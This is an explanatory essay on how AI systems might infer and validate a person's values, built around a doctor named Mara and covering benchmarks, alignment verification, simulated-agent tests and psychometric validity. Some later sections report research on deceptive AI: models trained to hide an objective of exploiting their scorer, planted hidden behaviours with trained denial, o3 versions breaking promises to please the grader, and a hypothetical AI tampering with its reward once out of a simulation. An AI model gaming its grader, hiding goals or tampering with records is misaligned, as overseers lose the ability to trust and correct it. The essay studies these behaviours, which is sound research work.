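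In each trial, a model reads a list of a user's past choices between two AI products. The product the user picked always combines one value with one superficial feature, and the rejected product combines a rival value with the opposite feature. For example, a user choosing legal software always picks a product that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few. The test question then swaps the features, so that one product avoids harm but sends few updates, and the other corrects past errors but sends many. The model has followed the value if it predicts that the user will pick the first product, and the feature if it predicts the second.

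The researchers used eleven values. Six were duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and repairing past wrongs, and five came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. A language model proposed 38 pairs of superficial features, such as formal and informal address, and the researchers used people's ratings to choose 20. They set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance. They made 400 combinations of values, features and fields. Each combination had records of three lengths (5, 20 or 40 past choices), and each record had ten test questions, for a total of 12,000 questions.

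Three groups of people helped check these materials. The first group, of 28 people, rated values and features on a scale from −2 (a deep value) to +2 (a shallow preference). The values averaged −0.98 and the features 0.34. When neutral ratings are excluded, the group classified the values and the 20 selected feature pairs correctly 91% of the time. The second group learned which value a user preferred and predicted which product the user would choose. Their predictions matched the value in 91% of 200 trials. The third group matched products to the combinations each was meant to express, with 98% accuracy.

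Nine models then answered the test questions and followed the value 30% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and every model did significantly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did no better, since the smaller version had the higher rate in three of five pairs. The rate also varied by value, with 51% for tradition and 42% for concern for everyone's welfare.

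A user who cares about avoiding harm and a user who cares about frequent updates would have made exactly the same forty choices, so the examples leave a model's initial odds between the two readings unchanged. This would explain why longer records made almost no difference, with rates of 31% for the shortest and 30% for the longest. The benchmark therefore measures how a model generalises by default when the evidence fits both readings equally well, not whether it can learn what people value. It may also exaggerate how strong that default is. The models had to name one option, so a model that considered the feature only slightly more likely to matter could still choose it nearly every time.

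Following the feature isn't always a mistake. The user chose frequent updates forty times, and some people care a lot about updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates. People might also have followed the feature, but they weren't asked the test question in any of the three checks, so there is no human score for comparison.

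A follow-up experiment is better evidence of a failing because it removed the ambiguity about what to predict. The researchers told the models to rely on the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences, but the average rose only to 33%. Asking models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and their explanations often mentioned the superficial features. Yet when told the user's preferred value, models identified the matching product about 95% of the time, so their difficulty was in inferring the value from a list of choices.

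All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for later ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests newer systems, including the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a related task in which the model has to apply a preference the user has expressed to a new situation where a similar reason holds. Models did worse on the new situations than on the original preference, although a reminder helped several of them. This suggests that generalising from preferences was still difficult. However, the task doesn't set a value against a superficial feature, so it can't show whether newer models would still score around 30%.

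An AI with the same default could easily misread Mara. Her record is full of presentations and ward rounds, so it might conclude that she wants to be at the front of the room. The remedy is to give it some choices in which being at the front conflicts with what she values. Suppose a user follows whatever she cares about 90% of the time. Three choices in which Mara gave up being at the front to keep the value would be (0.9 ÷ 0.1)³, or 729, times as probable if she cares about the value as if she cares about being at the front. Even an AI that started with a probability of only 30% for the value should end above 99%.

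### A short exam for agreement

Once Mara has settled on her priorities, the hospital may want to check whether an AI that plans her rota shares them. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this check to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions should separate agents that agree with the tester from those that don't.

They assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features. Suppose the tester prefers plan B to plan A. An AI with weights w′ agrees with her if

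w′ · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

where Φ adds up each feature over the course of a plan, counting later amounts for less. If there are two features, we can draw every possible pair of weights as a point on a plane. Each preference then draws a line through the origin that cuts the plane in half, and the AI's weights must lie on the correct side. Writing the differences as the rows of a table Δ turns the whole exam into one condition, Δw′ > 0.

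For example, let the features be patients helped and evenings at home, to which Mara gives weights of 2 and 7. Her rota sometimes makes her choose between an evening at home and helping 1, 2, 4 or 6 extra patients. She stays at home if the alternative is 1 or 2 patients, since 7 is more than 4, and goes to work for 4 or 6, since 7 is less than 8. If the AI's weights are p for patients and e for evenings, two questions are enough:

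- an evening against 2 patients, which requires −2p + e > 0
- an evening against 4 patients, which requires 4p − e > 0

An AI that agrees with Mara on both questions must also agree with her about 1 and 6 patients, so asking about those is redundant. An AI with weights of 1 and 5 fails the second question, because 4 − 5 is negative. An AI with weights of 2 and 5 passes both and makes every choice on this rota as Mara would, even though its weights differ from hers. But if the hospital later offered her 3 patients for an evening, she would stay at home (7 against 6) and the AI would send her to work (5 against 6). Passing the exam guarantees agreement only on the trade-offs it was designed to cover. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can be enough for every environment with the same situations and reward, but only for an idealised tester who can build any environment and see everything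 the AI would do in it.

In one grid world, an agent must reach a goal on an island without entering the water, and a tester can verify any rational agent exactly with two preference questions. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch which actions an agent takes, because the agent might act differently in the same place next time. In a driving simulation with an artificial tester, the best exams classified every candidate correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced an exam that was 72% accurate. Real people's answers may contradict each other or depend on things the chosen features leave out.

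The exact version of the exam requires a tester who can write down her own reward function. A looser version infers that function from her preferences between plans, but it still grades the AI against her answers, whose accuracy is in doubt in Mara's case. If respect is one of the features and she is too embarrassed to give it any weight, an AI that copied her denial could pass, while one that correctly inferred her wish for respect could fail. The exam also assumes that the AI uses the same features as the tester and that its answers reflect the reward it will act on. It can therefore show that an AI has adopted the priorities Mara states, but not that she has stated them correctly.

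### Predicting answers from a written description

A list in ordinary words doesn't make predictions by itself, so Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use two language models to produce them. The first is given some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. The second is given only the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. In one example, about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the second model put a 92% probability on "moral" when the profile emphasised individual liberty, and 94% on "immoral" when it put the collective good first.

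The score measures how much the profile improves the predictions:

information in the profile = error without it − error with it

Error means the average of −log(probability given to the person's actual answer), so confident mistakes count heavily. Suppose the error is 1.00 when the model is given nothing about the person, 0.80 when it is given her earlier ratings, and 0.85 when it is given only her profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile has kept 75% of the useful information. Sorensen and colleagues tested profiles on six datasets, which included political opinions, moral judgments and ratings of offensive language. On the four large ones, the best profiles kept over 70% of the useful information. They were also more informative than demographic facts on every dataset that included such facts except the political survey, where party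 loyalties were highly predictive.

The second model could have learned to treat certain phrases as a code unrelated to their meaning. To check this, the researchers gave another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match each profile to its predictions. It was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, which suggests that the predictions followed from what the words in the profiles mean.

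The hospital could test Mara's list in a similar way. An AI would write the list from half of her recorded decisions, and a separate model would predict the other half from the list alone. A list that omits weights or could describe any doctor should score badly. The lists people approve of can differ from the ones that score well. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 449 people made twenty choices between films. After each choice, some participants saw the system's guesses about their tastes and could keep or remove them. This feedback did not make predictions of other choices more accurate, but participants still preferred the profiles that used it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured accuracy with settings they chose afterwards, not the settings used to produce the profiles people saw. In a parallel experiment on moral dilemmas, the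 same kind of feedback improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

A high score on ordinary decisions can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the respect hypothesis and the patient-care hypothesis predict the same choice in 95 of Mara's next 100 decisions, and both are right in 90% of those. On the other five, the correct hypothesis is right 90% of the time and its rival 10%. Their overall scores are 90% and 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital should therefore report the five decisions separately and arrange more like them. At the end of their experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues picked pairs on which two models tended to disagree. But participants saw each prediction and rated its accuracy, which tests whether they endorse it. Asking them to choose before they saw the prediction would have tested the models against their actual choices.

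### Why a good prediction doesn't identify an end

A hypothesis can predict well, even on decisions chosen to separate it from its rivals, and still describe a means as an end. Someone who knows only that Mara wants money could predict that she will accept a pay rise, claim her expenses and compare mortgages. Her desire for money predicts many decisions because money helps with almost anything else she might want. An AI that chose which goals to list by their predictive scores would therefore tend to favour instrumental goals, which affect more decisions than most ends do.

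Many of the descriptions in Sorensen and colleagues' results are clearly not terminal goals. They include "Profanity tolerance" and "Appreciates simplicity", which help predict how someone will rate a comment or a chatbot's answer but don't explain what the person wants out of life. The researchers also warn that several values could support the same ratings, so the model that writes the profile may choose one arbitrarily.

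Designed choices can do more, because the hospital can remove the other benefits that respect might bring Mara. The scan-booking software removed one of them. The hospital could remove another, promotion, by offering the signed and unsigned shifts during her last month before she moves abroad to a job she has already secured. If she still prefers to sign, she is more likely to want respect for its own sake. But she may also be acting from habit, after twenty years of making sure her colleagues notice her work. Adding a small inconvenience, such as starting the signed shift an hour earlier, would help to test this. We would expect her to give up a habit more easily than something she really wants.

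She might stop caring about signed shifts in that last month even if respect was more than a means to her. She may want the respect of people she will go on working with, and have started to think about her new colleagues. The hospital can remove only the uses of respect that somebody has thought of. And because any behaviour fits any goal under some account of how she chooses, even a long series of experiments has to rely on assumptions about habit and error.

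Some of the most important choices can't be arranged. A hospital can't abolish suffering to see whether Mara misses caring for people, and her prediction of how she would feel is weak evidence. Even when the hospital can arrange the choice, nobody knows how often this procedure would mistake a habit for an end. Measuring that would require subjects whose ends the experimenter already knew.

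## Can the method be tested on agents whose goals are known?

Nobody can look up what Mara ultimately wants, but a programmer can build a simulated doctor with a chosen goal. In a known-goal test, the hospital hides that goal from an AI, asks the AI to infer it from the simulated doctor's behaviour, and checks the answer. The test scores the method that produced Mara's list, so a good score supports the list only to the extent that Mara resembles the simulated doctors in the ways that matter to the method.

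### Running the test

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its experiment with signed and unsigned shifts mistakes a habit for an end. It could proceed as follows:

1. Build many simulated doctors that differ in skill, patience and circumstances.
2. Give each one a goal and a flaw. For example, 200 want respect for its own sake, and another 200 want only to help patients but sign their work out of habit.
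3. Hide the goals from the AI, and show it only what it would see of a real doctor.
4. Compare its inferences with the hidden goals.
5. Repeat the test on whole kinds of doctor that nobody used in developing the method.

Suppose the AI reports a wish for respect in 160 of the 200 doctors who have one (80%), and in 30 of the 200 who act from habit (15%). If the two explanations started out equally likely for Mara, then by Bayes' rule a report that she wants respect would raise the probability of that explanation to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.15), or about 84%. But the 15% depends on how strong the programmers made the habits. If real habits are stronger, the AI could mistake them for goals much more often.

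The fifth step guards against a method that has only learned the peculiarities of the programmers' code. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of new doctors of familiar kinds, but only 60% of habit-driven doctors when it has trained on none. The 60% is the better guide to its performance on Mara, because the programmers built no doctors exactly like her. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this design to predict the preferences of 298 artificial agents from descriptions of their training. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

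### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn a model of people's errors from data instead of assuming one. It describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that wrongly assumed the student was impatient might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

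Their test used simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One kind of agent planned perfectly, and another saw only nearby rewards. Two kinds overvalued immediate rewards; one gave in to temptation, and the other took long detours to avoid it. Of the last two, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed and the other was underconfident. Each kind also had a version that chose with random noise, which made twelve in all.

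In the main version, a neural network learned how an agent plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other examples. To score each inference, the researchers had an ideal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

| How the program modelled the agent's planning | Average share of the true reward earned |
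|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The version that earned 2.6% was good at predicting behaviour. It predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves on new grids, compared with 62% for the version that learned from known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, since behaviour alone can't separate goals from planning. With real people, the researchers would have seen the accurate predictions but had no way to discover that the inferred goals were wrong.

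Learning the errors also had a drawback, because it relied on a neural network that only approximates planning. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the share for the perfect agent from 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more mixed, since the exact planner did better on all six kinds of agent without noise, but its share fell to 8.7% on two of the noisy ones.

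Both successful learning methods assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Mara, for example, might estimate well how long a ward round will take but always underestimate how long her paperwork will take.

### Going straight from behaviour to goals

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an error model. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of agent.

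They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In one experiment, the arm in the examples only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot that learned the task from the inferred rewards scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means reaching it. A robot that learned from the true rewards scored 0.90, and programs that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

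The method handled consistent errors better than random ones, because it can learn to reverse a consistent error. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, the goal can be inferred as precisely as if the arm reached straight for it. But a network that had learned to reverse this error would infer the mirror image of a competent person's goal. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible inference as data accumulates, if the behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution.

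Even the best inference depends on the mix of agents in the training data. When several goals could explain the same behaviour, the method approaches an average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose 1,000 simulated doctors stay late and have identical records. The programmers made 700 of them want respect, while the other 300 want to be at home but misjudge the time. An ideal program would put the probability that Mara wants respect at 70%, because the programmers chose that mix.

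The method also needs many examples with known rewards. In a harder version of the robot task, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the researchers cut the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. When the labels didn't cover some situations the robot might reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

### Training on simulated users

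One proposal would use simulated agents to train the AI as well as to test it. The inspiration is AlphaGo, the program that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. It learned from the results of its games, even though nobody could write down what makes a good move. Similarly, an AI would share a virtual world with many simulated users, infer what each one wants, and help. Its score would depend on the goals each user had at the start, so it couldn't raise its score by changing those goals to easier ones. After enough practice, it would start helping real people.

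Go has a clear score because the rules define winning. Tests with simulated users also have one, because programmers wrote the users' goals, but the programmers must decide in advance which behaviour counts as a flaw. For example, a smoker might say he wants to quit but keep smoking. If the simulated users include people with addictions they would rather not have, the AI will learn to help him quit, but if they include people who complain about things they enjoy, it will learn to bring him cigarettes and ignore the complaints.

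The programmers could try to avoid the choice by giving simulated smokers both goals, relief from cravings and good health. A very capable AI might serve both by suppressing withdrawal symptoms and curing lung cancer. A less capable one would still have to choose, and might keep the smokers smoking.

Another objection is that an AI will have options in the real world that it never had in training. Suppose the simulation stores each user's satisfaction as a number in the computer's memory. An AI whose goal is to satisfy users and an AI whose goal is a high number will behave identically, and can both earn perfect scores, as long as neither can tamper with the memory. Once they are powerful enough to tamper with such records, only the first will still help users. The programmers could allow tampering inside the simulation to see which AIs try it, but they can include only the kinds they have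 thought of, and a deceptive AI might wait until it is out of the simulation to tamper.

### Language models with planted goals

Unlike agents on a grid, language models can deny having a goal, as Mara did. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting its own scoring system and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. This is encouraging, but the exercise covered only one objective and four teams, and no team can repeat it once it knows the answer.

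AuditBench makes such tests repeatable by using an AI as the investigator. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could question a model before submitting ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with the best additional tool.

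Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51% for one group of models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour, but 22% for a group that had learned from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. The scoring is also generous for our purposes, because an AI allowed ten guesses about Mara would probably include respect. Some of the planted behaviours, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on, are hardly goals.

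In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor had to describe a model's hidden quirk without a list of candidates, or conclude that there was none. Its most common wrong answer was a vague, benign-sounding goal that could apply to most models. Forer's students accepted similarly vague descriptions of themselves, but researchers who know the planted quirk can mark such an answer wrong.

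Known-goal tests can also include subjects that give false explanations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently cited irrelevant facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting the model's internal computations. When they were false or missing, the best of those tools improved accuracy by only 3–5 percentage points. A method that relies on Mara's stated reasons could therefore score very well on candid subjects and still fail on her.

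The way researchers train the test models can also distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with the same hidden rules but a different training method. Many of the original models had lost some of their general ability to converse and reason, and the new method largely restored it. The researchers then tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate computations into words. Its ability to find the hidden rule tended to improve most in the models that had regained the most general ability. Some of the tool's earlier failures may therefore have been due to damage from the original training.

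### Correcting a measure before using it

Known-goal tests are especially useful when they expose a bad measure before anyone relies on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whose preferences a language model follows when it writes code. The candidates included its users, its developer, and the grader (the automated process that scores its answers during training). They trained models on invented documents saying that one of these parties preferred a certain coding style, then checked whether the models adopted that style.

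They first tried this on three models, each trained to please a different party, and it failed. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Their written reasoning showed that they took other parties' preferences as evidence of what their own party would want. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a style and inferred that the leadership would want it too.

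The researchers then made the parties disagree. In one set of documents, the grader wanted one style and users wanted the opposite, while another set reversed this. On short programming tasks, the grader-pleasing model used a style 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted it than when users did. The new measure identified the right party for all three models on these tasks.

Next they applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, whose goals nobody knew. They gave a late version documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task and the leadership wanted honesty. The model broke an explicit promise in order to finish 87% of the time. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The earlier tests on known targets make it more credible that this difference reflects a tendency to follow the grader.

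The exception in those tests was the user-pleasing model, which sided slightly with the grader on average on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because separate checks had shown that it learned its target less thoroughly than the other two. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows that researchers can be less certain of a goal planted in a language model than of a goal in a grid world, where the goal is the table of rewards the agent pursues. Researchers should therefore decide which subjects qualify before they run the test, just as they should fix an error model in advance.

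The measure also doesn't separate ends from means. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and would follow the grader either way. Mara's wish for respect raises the same problem. A known-goal test for her case would need some subjects in which the wish for respect was planted as an end and others in which it was planted only as a means.

### From artificial agents to Mara

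For a score on simulated doctors to apply to Mara, she would have to resemble them in several ways:

- Her errors would have to work like theirs, and carry over from the tasks in the test to the decisions that matter.
- Her goals would need the same form. If every simulated doctor has fixed priorities, the score says little about someone whose priorities change with circumstances.
- What she says would have to relate to what she wants in the same way, including when she is embarrassed.
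- Each goal would have to be about as common among real doctors as among the simulated ones.

The hospital could partly test this by leaving whole kinds of agent out of development, such as simulated doctors who hide embarrassing goals, and then seeing how the method does on them. Success would show that the method can handle at least one flaw it wasn't developed on. But people may differ from all the simulated kinds in some way that the programmers overlooked. Working on nine out of ten held-out kinds therefore doesn't mean the method has a 90% chance of working on people, since people aren't a random draw from the kinds that programmers invent. A second team could make the test harder by building the held-out kinds without knowing how the method works.

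Real people with assigned goals are a closer match. In Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander study, the pilots made their own mistakes, and the researchers knew where the pilots were supposed to land. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several other studies that used tasks with known goals to estimate people's skill or their mistaken beliefs about how things move. These tasks can show how people misjudge gravity, but not how they deceive themselves about wanting respect, because reaching a landing pad isn't a goal that people are embarrassed by or have built careers around.

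Even if simulated smokers acted and talked exactly like real ones, testing an AI on them would not settle whether a real smoker's goal is to smoke or to be healthy. Suppose two teams build such simulations. The first team codes a desire for health as the goal and the craving as a flaw. The second codes smoking as the goal and treats the talk of quitting as a flaw, a habit of saying what doctors like to hear. An AI trained on either population could score 100% on it, and the two AIs would give a real smoker opposite help. If the teams swapped AIs, both would score 0%, which would reveal the disagreement but not who was right. Each simulation has a correct answer about which part is the mistake because a programmer wrote one, and adding more simulated smokers would only repeat that programmer's decision.

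This matters less when nearly everyone would agree on what the mistake is. A pilot who misjudges gravity will steer differently once she knows how strong it is. Likewise, if Mara stays late only because she misjudges her paperwork, a warning may send her home. Known-goal tests can measure how well an AI detects errors like these. For disputed cases, such as smoking or the wish for respect, the hospital should report the scores separately and state what the programmers chose to count as a flaw.

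## Does agreement between different kinds of evidence count as validation?

Simulated doctors can't settle whether Mara wants respect, but the hospital has several kinds of evidence about Mara herself, including what she says, what her colleagues say and what she chooses. If these all agree, that might confirm the AI's list. Psychologists have used this kind of agreement since the 1950s to validate measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety.

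### Validating a measure without an answer key

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests for which no outside standard is good enough. It calls the hidden attribute being tested a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of that attribute. In one example, researchers check a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. His ratings are then no better as a standard than the test, so it is sensible to treat both as evidence about the same attribute. Mara's verdict on her list is likewise only evidence, unless her present endorsement is the standard.

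A construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. Suppose a test is meant to measure how prone students are to anxiety. High scorers' palms sweat more when someone tells them they have failed an exam (a correlation of 0.50), their friends rate them as more tense (0.45), and electric shocks disrupt their thinking more (0.55). If the test really measured academic ambition, scores should be related to social class and career aims. They aren't, and these missing correlations support the anxiety interpretation as much as the positive ones do.

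The hypothesis that Mara wants respect for its own sake also implies a network of predictions. If it is right, she should prefer signed work to anonymous work, mind criticism from colleagues more than from strangers, and keep up her relationship with the senior consultant even though software now books the scans. Successes in such different situations are stronger evidence than three successes in the same situation, because a rival explanation has to account for all of them. Habit could explain any number of signed shifts, but not why a colleague's criticism upsets her for days.

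If a prediction fails, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or someone may have run the study badly. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise whichever they think is at fault, but require them to test the revision on new data. An AI that responds to a failure by changing "respect" to "respect from senior colleagues" must then test the new hypothesis by predicting decisions it hasn't seen. Everyone must also mean the same thing by "respect", or evidence that convinces one person may not convince another.

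People can come to trust a measure more than the judgment that first gave it credibility. They trusted thermometers at first because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. The readings then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature, and physicists later explained why mercury expands. Now we trust the thermometer when it disagrees with our hands. In principle, we could come to trust an AI's report over Mara's denial in the same way, but the AI would need a comparable record of finding regularities that her own account misses.

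### A matrix for respect and closeness

Every score reflects both the attribute and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, mention ratings of teachers in which intelligence and quality of voice correlated at 0.63. The raters' general impression of each teacher had probably influenced all their ratings. To separate the two effects, Campbell and Fiske measure several attributes by several methods and compare all the correlations.

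Correlations require many people, so suppose the hospital studies 200 doctors, including Mara. Each doctor rates how much she wants respect from colleagues and closeness to her family, and three colleagues rate her on both. The hospital also records how often each doctor picks signed over anonymous shifts, and how often she gives up extra pay for an evening with her family. These invented figures show a good result. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

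| | Respect (self) | Closeness (self) | Respect (colleagues) | Closeness (colleagues) | Respect (choices) | Closeness (choices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect (self) | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Closeness (self) | 0.25 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Respect (colleagues) | **0.45** | 0.10 | (0.80) | | | |
| Closeness (colleagues) | 0.08 | **0.50** | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Respect (choices) | **0.40** | 0.05 | **0.42** | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
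| Closeness (choices) | 0.06 | **0.45** | 0.09 | **0.48** | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The bold figures are correlations between different measures of the same goal. They should be well above zero (convergent validity) and higher than the correlations between different goals (discriminant validity). Here they range from 0.40 to 0.50, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 for different goals measured by different methods and 0.20 to 0.30 for different goals measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske found that most real measures fail the same-method comparison. They also ask that the goals relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three goals, so the hospital would have to add boredom.

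Other results would count against the AI's list or the evidence for it:

| Same goal, different methods | Different goals, same method | Different goals, different methods | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | The scores mostly reflect the method |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Respect and closeness may be one goal, such as a wish to be valued by other people |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | The measures are poor, or the goal differs from one setting to another |

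Real data can look as bad as the first row. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the peer ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

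Like a repeated survey, even the good matrix can't reveal a flattering bias that everyone shares equally. Its correlations would also be much the same if the doctors wanted respect only as a means to promotion. The matrix supports using the measures to compare doctors, but the hospital still has to look at Mara's own scores and test what happens when respect stops being useful to her.

### What held up in Schwartz's theory of values

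Schwartz's theory of basic values is the most widely tested attempt to measure what people care about. His original list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Mara's wish for respect would fall near achievement and power, across the circle from the concern for others in her first and third goals. The circle is a nomological network because it predicts which values correlate most and least.

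*Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) tested these predictions on 318 sets of correlations, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The study sorted the sets into eight groups by the similarity of their patterns. Three groups, containing 151 of the sets, fitted the circle well. In the two that clearly failed, the values split into two clumps, with openness, achievement and power in one and tradition, security and concern for others in the other. Culture alone didn't explain the differences, since Eastern European studies appeared in both a failing group and a better one. The questionnaire, the survey method and the respondents' age also seemed to matter.

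One group's data passed the statistical test but still contradicted the theory. All ten values lay in one half of the circle, and values that should have conflicted had a correlation of 0.62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that people were rating everything high or everything low. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting a person's average rating from her score on each value. If Mara's ratings average 4.6 and her achievement items average 4.1, her corrected achievement score is −0.5. The correction removes a general habit of agreeing, but not a reluctance to admit to one value.

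Later results are better. Schwartz has since divided the ten values into 19, and *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the new questionnaire on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and the values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. The order came from multidimensional scaling, which places values that correlate strongly close together on a map. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that this technique tends to produce circles, but that bias wouldn't put 19 values in the right order, so the result is still impressive.

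Researchers have also recovered much of the scheme from a different questionnaire. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) built valid measures of eight of the ten original values from Rokeach's questions, although four of the eight rest on only one or two questions. However, this is agreement between two questionnaires, and both depend on people describing themselves.

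Comparing groups requires a further property, measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in each group. A simple model of an answer is

answer = a + b × strength of the value + error

Configural invariance, the weakest form, requires the same questions to measure the same values everywhere. Metric invariance also requires b to be equal, so that a stronger value raises answers by the same amount. Scalar invariance also requires a to be equal. Suppose doctors in two countries both want admiration at a strength of 4, and b is 1 in both. If admitting this is bad manners in the second country, a might be 0 in the first and −1 in the second, and the average answers would be 4 and 3. Correlations within each country would still be sound, but an AI that compared the averages would conclude that the second country's doctors care less about admiration.

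Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for almost all of the 19 values. With an earlier 21-item questionnaire, researchers could distinguish only seven values, and those had metric but not scalar invariance, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*. Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of "emancipative" values, rejects the strictest invariance requirements, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values. But without something like scalar invariance, the hospital can't tell whether Mara scores low on respect because she wants it less or because she grew up where people don't admit to wanting it.

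Schwartz's theory also describes differences between people. People who prize achievement may tend to care less about helping others, even though Mara cares a great deal about both. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* treats the pattern across people and the pattern within one person as separate claims that need separate tests. The questionnaires also measure how much people value things without establishing which of them people want for their own sake.

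### Language models as measuring instruments

A language model could fill in a values questionnaire on Mara's behalf after reading about her, or infer her values from what she writes. Recent work gives reasons to distrust the questionnaire method. In a study reported in *GYROval*, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Such questionnaires include reversed items, so that someone who agrees with "I want people to admire me" should disagree with "I don't care what people think of me". Scores on the normal and reversed items had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but 0.61 to 0.81 in the models. Habits of responding, such as agreeing with whatever the item says, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

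These models were answering for themselves, so the figures don't show how well a model answers for someone it has studied. They do show that a questionnaire validated on people isn't automatically valid when a model fills it in. Other researchers have recovered Schwartz's circle from models' answers, but only with particular prompts. Models were presumably also trained on much writing about Schwartz, so finding the circle in their answers is weaker evidence than finding it in people's.

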